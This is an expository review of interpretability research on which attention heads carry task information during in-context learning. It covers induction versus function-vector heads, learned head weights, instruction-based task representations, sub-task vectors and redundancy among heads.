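In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For the induction score, they ran each model on 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens, and measured how strongly each head attended to the token it would need to copy. Their function-vector score is the average indirect effect. They took the top 2% of heads on each score.

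In seven of the models, the two groups had no heads in common. In the others, they shared 5–15%. The lack of overlap means little in the smallest models, where 2% of heads is only one to three heads. The two scores are also correlated. In most models, function-vector heads had higher induction scores than 90–95% of heads, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

Yin and Steinhardt then removed up to 20% of the heads in each model, replacing their outputs with averages, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy most, but removing induction heads also hurt it more than removing random ones. Because the scores are correlated, some of the removed induction heads may also have been function-vector heads. When the researchers spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads hurt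 accuracy about as little as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally.

Part of the advantage of function-vector heads comes from selection, because the researchers chose heads that scored high on helping with this sort of prompt. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by using different tasks for scoring and testing. The result for induction heads doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that a head can attend to the example answers, and perhaps cluster by task as a result, while the model barely depends on that head.

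*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had given induction heads a much larger role. Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement to the earlier paper's measure, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads on that measure, though less so as models grow.

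Induction heads can also develop into function-vector heads during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight training checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had behaved like induction heads early on, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. They saw no heads change in the other direction.

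They offer two conjectures about why some heads seem to change from induction heads to function-vector heads during training. The first is that induction helps the model learn a more effective mechanism, which then replaces it, although this doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second is that these heads perform both functions, and their induction scores fall as their attention spreads. In that case, heads that score high only on the function-vector measure should matter less, but removing them hurt accuracy substantially. Under either conjecture, a head could cluster by task at two points in training for different reasons.

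### Learning a weight for every head

A function vector gives each chosen head a weight of one and every other head a weight of zero. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, replaced this with learned weights. For each layer $\ell$ they calculated

$$v_\ell^t = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\, \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

where $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the mean output of head $j$ on task $t$ and $\omega_{\ell j}$ is its weight. They added each layer's vector to the residual stream at that layer, ran GPT-J on prompts with shuffled answers, and adjusted the 448 weights to make the right answer more likely. The model itself stayed fixed.

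The table shows accuracy without examples in the prompt for five of their 15 tasks. The last row averages all 15.

| Task | Plain function vector | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 35.2% | 53.5% |
| English to French | 23.4% | 53.5% |
| Product to company | 29.3% | 66.4% |
| Person to occupation | 4.3% | 36.3% |
| Finding the place name in a sentence | 37.9% | 27.3% |
| Average of 15 tasks | 24.5% | 41.2% |

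With five shuffled examples in the prompt, the averages were 53.3% and 65.6%. Across both settings, the learned weights had the highest accuracy of the five vector methods in 29 of 30 comparisons, and their lead over all the others was statistically significant in 19.

These gains don't show that a task representation is spread over all 448 heads. The learned version also had 10,000 training samples per task, and it changed every layer instead of one. Changing every layer may matter less than the training, since Todd and colleagues found that adding each head's output at its own layer worked about as well as adding the whole function vector at one layer.

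We can't tell from the weights how many heads matter. They lay between -3 and 3, and Saglam and colleagues saw no meaningful pattern in them. Every weight started as a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and 99.7% of such draws fall in that range. Nothing pushed the weights of unhelpful heads towards zero, so a head that made no difference could have kept its starting weight. When Hu and colleagues penalised the weights in their addition experiment, only 33 of 1,024 heads kept substantial weights.

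### The same task from instructions

A prompt can also give a task as an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", with no examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* compares the 20 heads with the largest causal effects for instructions with the 20 for examples, using about 50 tasks. The two sets shared seven heads in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Two random sets of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average, so the overlap is more than chance would explain, but most of the heads differ.

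The top heads for instructions also had smaller effects than the top heads for examples, which suggests that the model relies on more heads for instructions. The paper also builds mixed vectors, choosing heads with one kind of prompt and recording their outputs on the other. Vectors that used instruction-chosen heads on example prompts usually worked better than vectors that used example-chosen heads on instruction prompts. So the heads that matter for instructions seem to also play a small part when the prompt has examples, while the heads that matter for examples seem to play less of a part when the prompt has instructions.

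Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding either one, as one would expect if they carried different information. But adding the same vector twice worked about as well for some models, so part of the benefit comes from adding a larger vector.

The paper measures causal effects, not clusters. But a head that clusters prompts by task when they contain examples may well not do so when they contain instructions, because the model may then identify the task largely elsewhere. A researcher could test this by presenting each task in both forms and recalculating the cluster score over all the prompts together. If no single head groups the prompts by task across both forms, a common representation might still exist in a sum of heads or in a form that function vectors don't capture. The paper says it can't rule one out.

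### Tasks that need more than one vector

Most of the tasks so far have one-word answers. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) built a set of 3,096 more varied tasks, such as rewriting a sentence as a command or labelling its parts of speech. They tested Hendel-style task vectors from Llama-3-8B and had another language model score the results out of ten for format and for correctness.

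A single vector worked well on some tasks but not others. With the vector for "translate into French", the model translated a sentence about a dystopian novel almost as it did when given examples. On the parts-of-speech task, it only repeated the sentence, although it could do the task when given examples. Scores for format were consistently higher than scores for correctness, so a vector often carried enough information for the model to give the right kind of answer but not the correct one.

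To find out why, Tikhonov and colleagues made an artificial task with several parts. The input describes a car, and the output lists its colour, city and model in a fixed computer-readable format. They compared the usual single vector with a series of "sub-task vectors". They took these from successive positions in the last example's output and inserted them at the matching points as the model wrote its own output. The table gives the average probability of the correct token over 100 tests.

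| Token to predict | No vector | Single vector | Sub-task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| the car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| the word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| the car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| the word "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| the car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The gains on "color", "city" and "model" are weak evidence for sub-tasks, because these words are the same in every example and the inserted vector may already contain the next word. The gains on the values are more convincing. The example often had a different city, so the vector must have carried something like "give the city here".

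The paper's claim that complex tasks rely on several vectors therefore rests mainly on one artificial task in one model. The results on the 3,096 tasks show that a single vector often fails, but they don't explain why. Tikhonov and colleagues repeat the claim in the abstract of their ACL 2026 workshop version. The claim does fit the Gemma 3 result, in which a vector from prompts that asked for an antonym and then a second task induced only the antonym.

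These experiments replaced the whole residual stream, so they don't show how many heads a task representation needs. They suggest that for a task with several parts, a head's output at one position could cluster by the next step instead of the whole task. Two tasks that both begin by naming a colour might then fall into the same cluster.

### When one head covers for another

The heads that carry a task are also hard to count because removing one may change very little. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* found that a model's in-context learning depends in a complicated way on which heads are missing, and is not a sum of each head's separate contribution. One possibility it raises is that a later mechanism relies on two heads but still works reasonably well with only one of them.

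In an invented example, heads P and Q each write an "antonym" signal of strength 1 in the same direction, and later layers apply the antonym rule whenever their total strength is at least 1. On a prompt with shuffled answers, neither head writes the signal.

| Experiment | Total signal | Does the model give antonyms? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 2 | yes |
| Ordinary prompt, P removed | 1 | yes |
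| Ordinary prompt, Q removed | 1 | yes |
| Ordinary prompt, both removed | 0 | no |
| Shuffled prompt | 0 | no |
| Shuffled prompt, P's ordinary output inserted | 1 | yes |

A researcher who removed one head at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing both heads together, or patching P's output into the shuffled prompt, shows that this conclusion is wrong.

Patching one head at a time has the opposite weakness. It misses heads that work only in combination, so using both tests covers both cases.

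In the example, Q always writes its signal. A backup head may instead respond only when another head is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes such a response in language models. After one layer of attention heads was removed, a later layer appeared to take over its function. As a result, a component's direct contribution to the output and how much worse the model did without it were less closely related than one would expect.

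Replacing a single head's output can trigger the same response. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) did this for individual heads in several models, including Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of text. For many of the heads in later layers, the parts of the model after the head partly compensated, leaving a small but noticeable change in the output.

An informal forum post, *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning*, describes a test in which Llama-3-8B was given pairs such as (28, 59) and (13, 29), where the rule is to double the first number and add 3. Removing every attention head in layers 10 and 11 hardly changed the answer. The residual stream first transferred something like the task at layer 12 before the removal and at layer 14 after it. Heads in layer 13 also became much more active. The post illustrates compensation, but it covers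 only one task and gives no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how common compensation is.

A researcher can tell whether Q is a permanent copy or a backup by removing P while holding Q's output at its value from the ordinary run. The model still gives antonyms if Q always writes the signal, but stops giving them if Q writes it only when P is missing.

Removing heads jointly takes many more runs than removing them one at a time. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads but 523,776 pairs of heads, before counting larger groups. A practical approach is to use patching to find candidate heads, then remove those in groups, and to remove random groups of the same size from the same layers as a control.

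### A share, a copy or a by-product

Clustering by task in a single head therefore has at least three possible explanations. The head may hold part of a signal that works only when several heads contribute. It may hold a complete copy of a signal that other heads also write. Or the clusters may be a by-product of another process, such as copying example answers that the model doesn't need.

A cluster score can't separate these cases. If ten heads each write a tenth of the necessary signal in the same direction, with content noise reduced in proportion, each clusters as well as a head that writes all of it, because the score ignores the length of the outputs. In simple versions of the three cases, interventions give different results:

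| What the head holds | Remove it alone | Insert its output alone | Insert it at several times its strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share | some loss | little effect | the model does the task |
| A copy | little or no loss | the model does the task | the model does the task |
| A by-product | little or no loss | little effect | little effect |

Results from real heads may be less clear. If each head holds a different piece of the task, amplifying one head won't supply the other pieces. Amplifying a by-product could also push the model towards French words without making it translate. And a head may need general signals from other heads before its own signal has any effect, as the three addition heads did.

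A whole head may also be too large a unit. In the image model, replacing a head's output only at some positions worked better than replacing it everywhere. For head (26,3), a researcher could look for other decoder heads that separate the four tasks in the same way, then remove them together at the blank cell only. If this hurts performance much more than removing (26,3) alone, and more than removing the same number of low-scoring heads from the same layers, then (26,3) is probably one of several heads that carry the signal.
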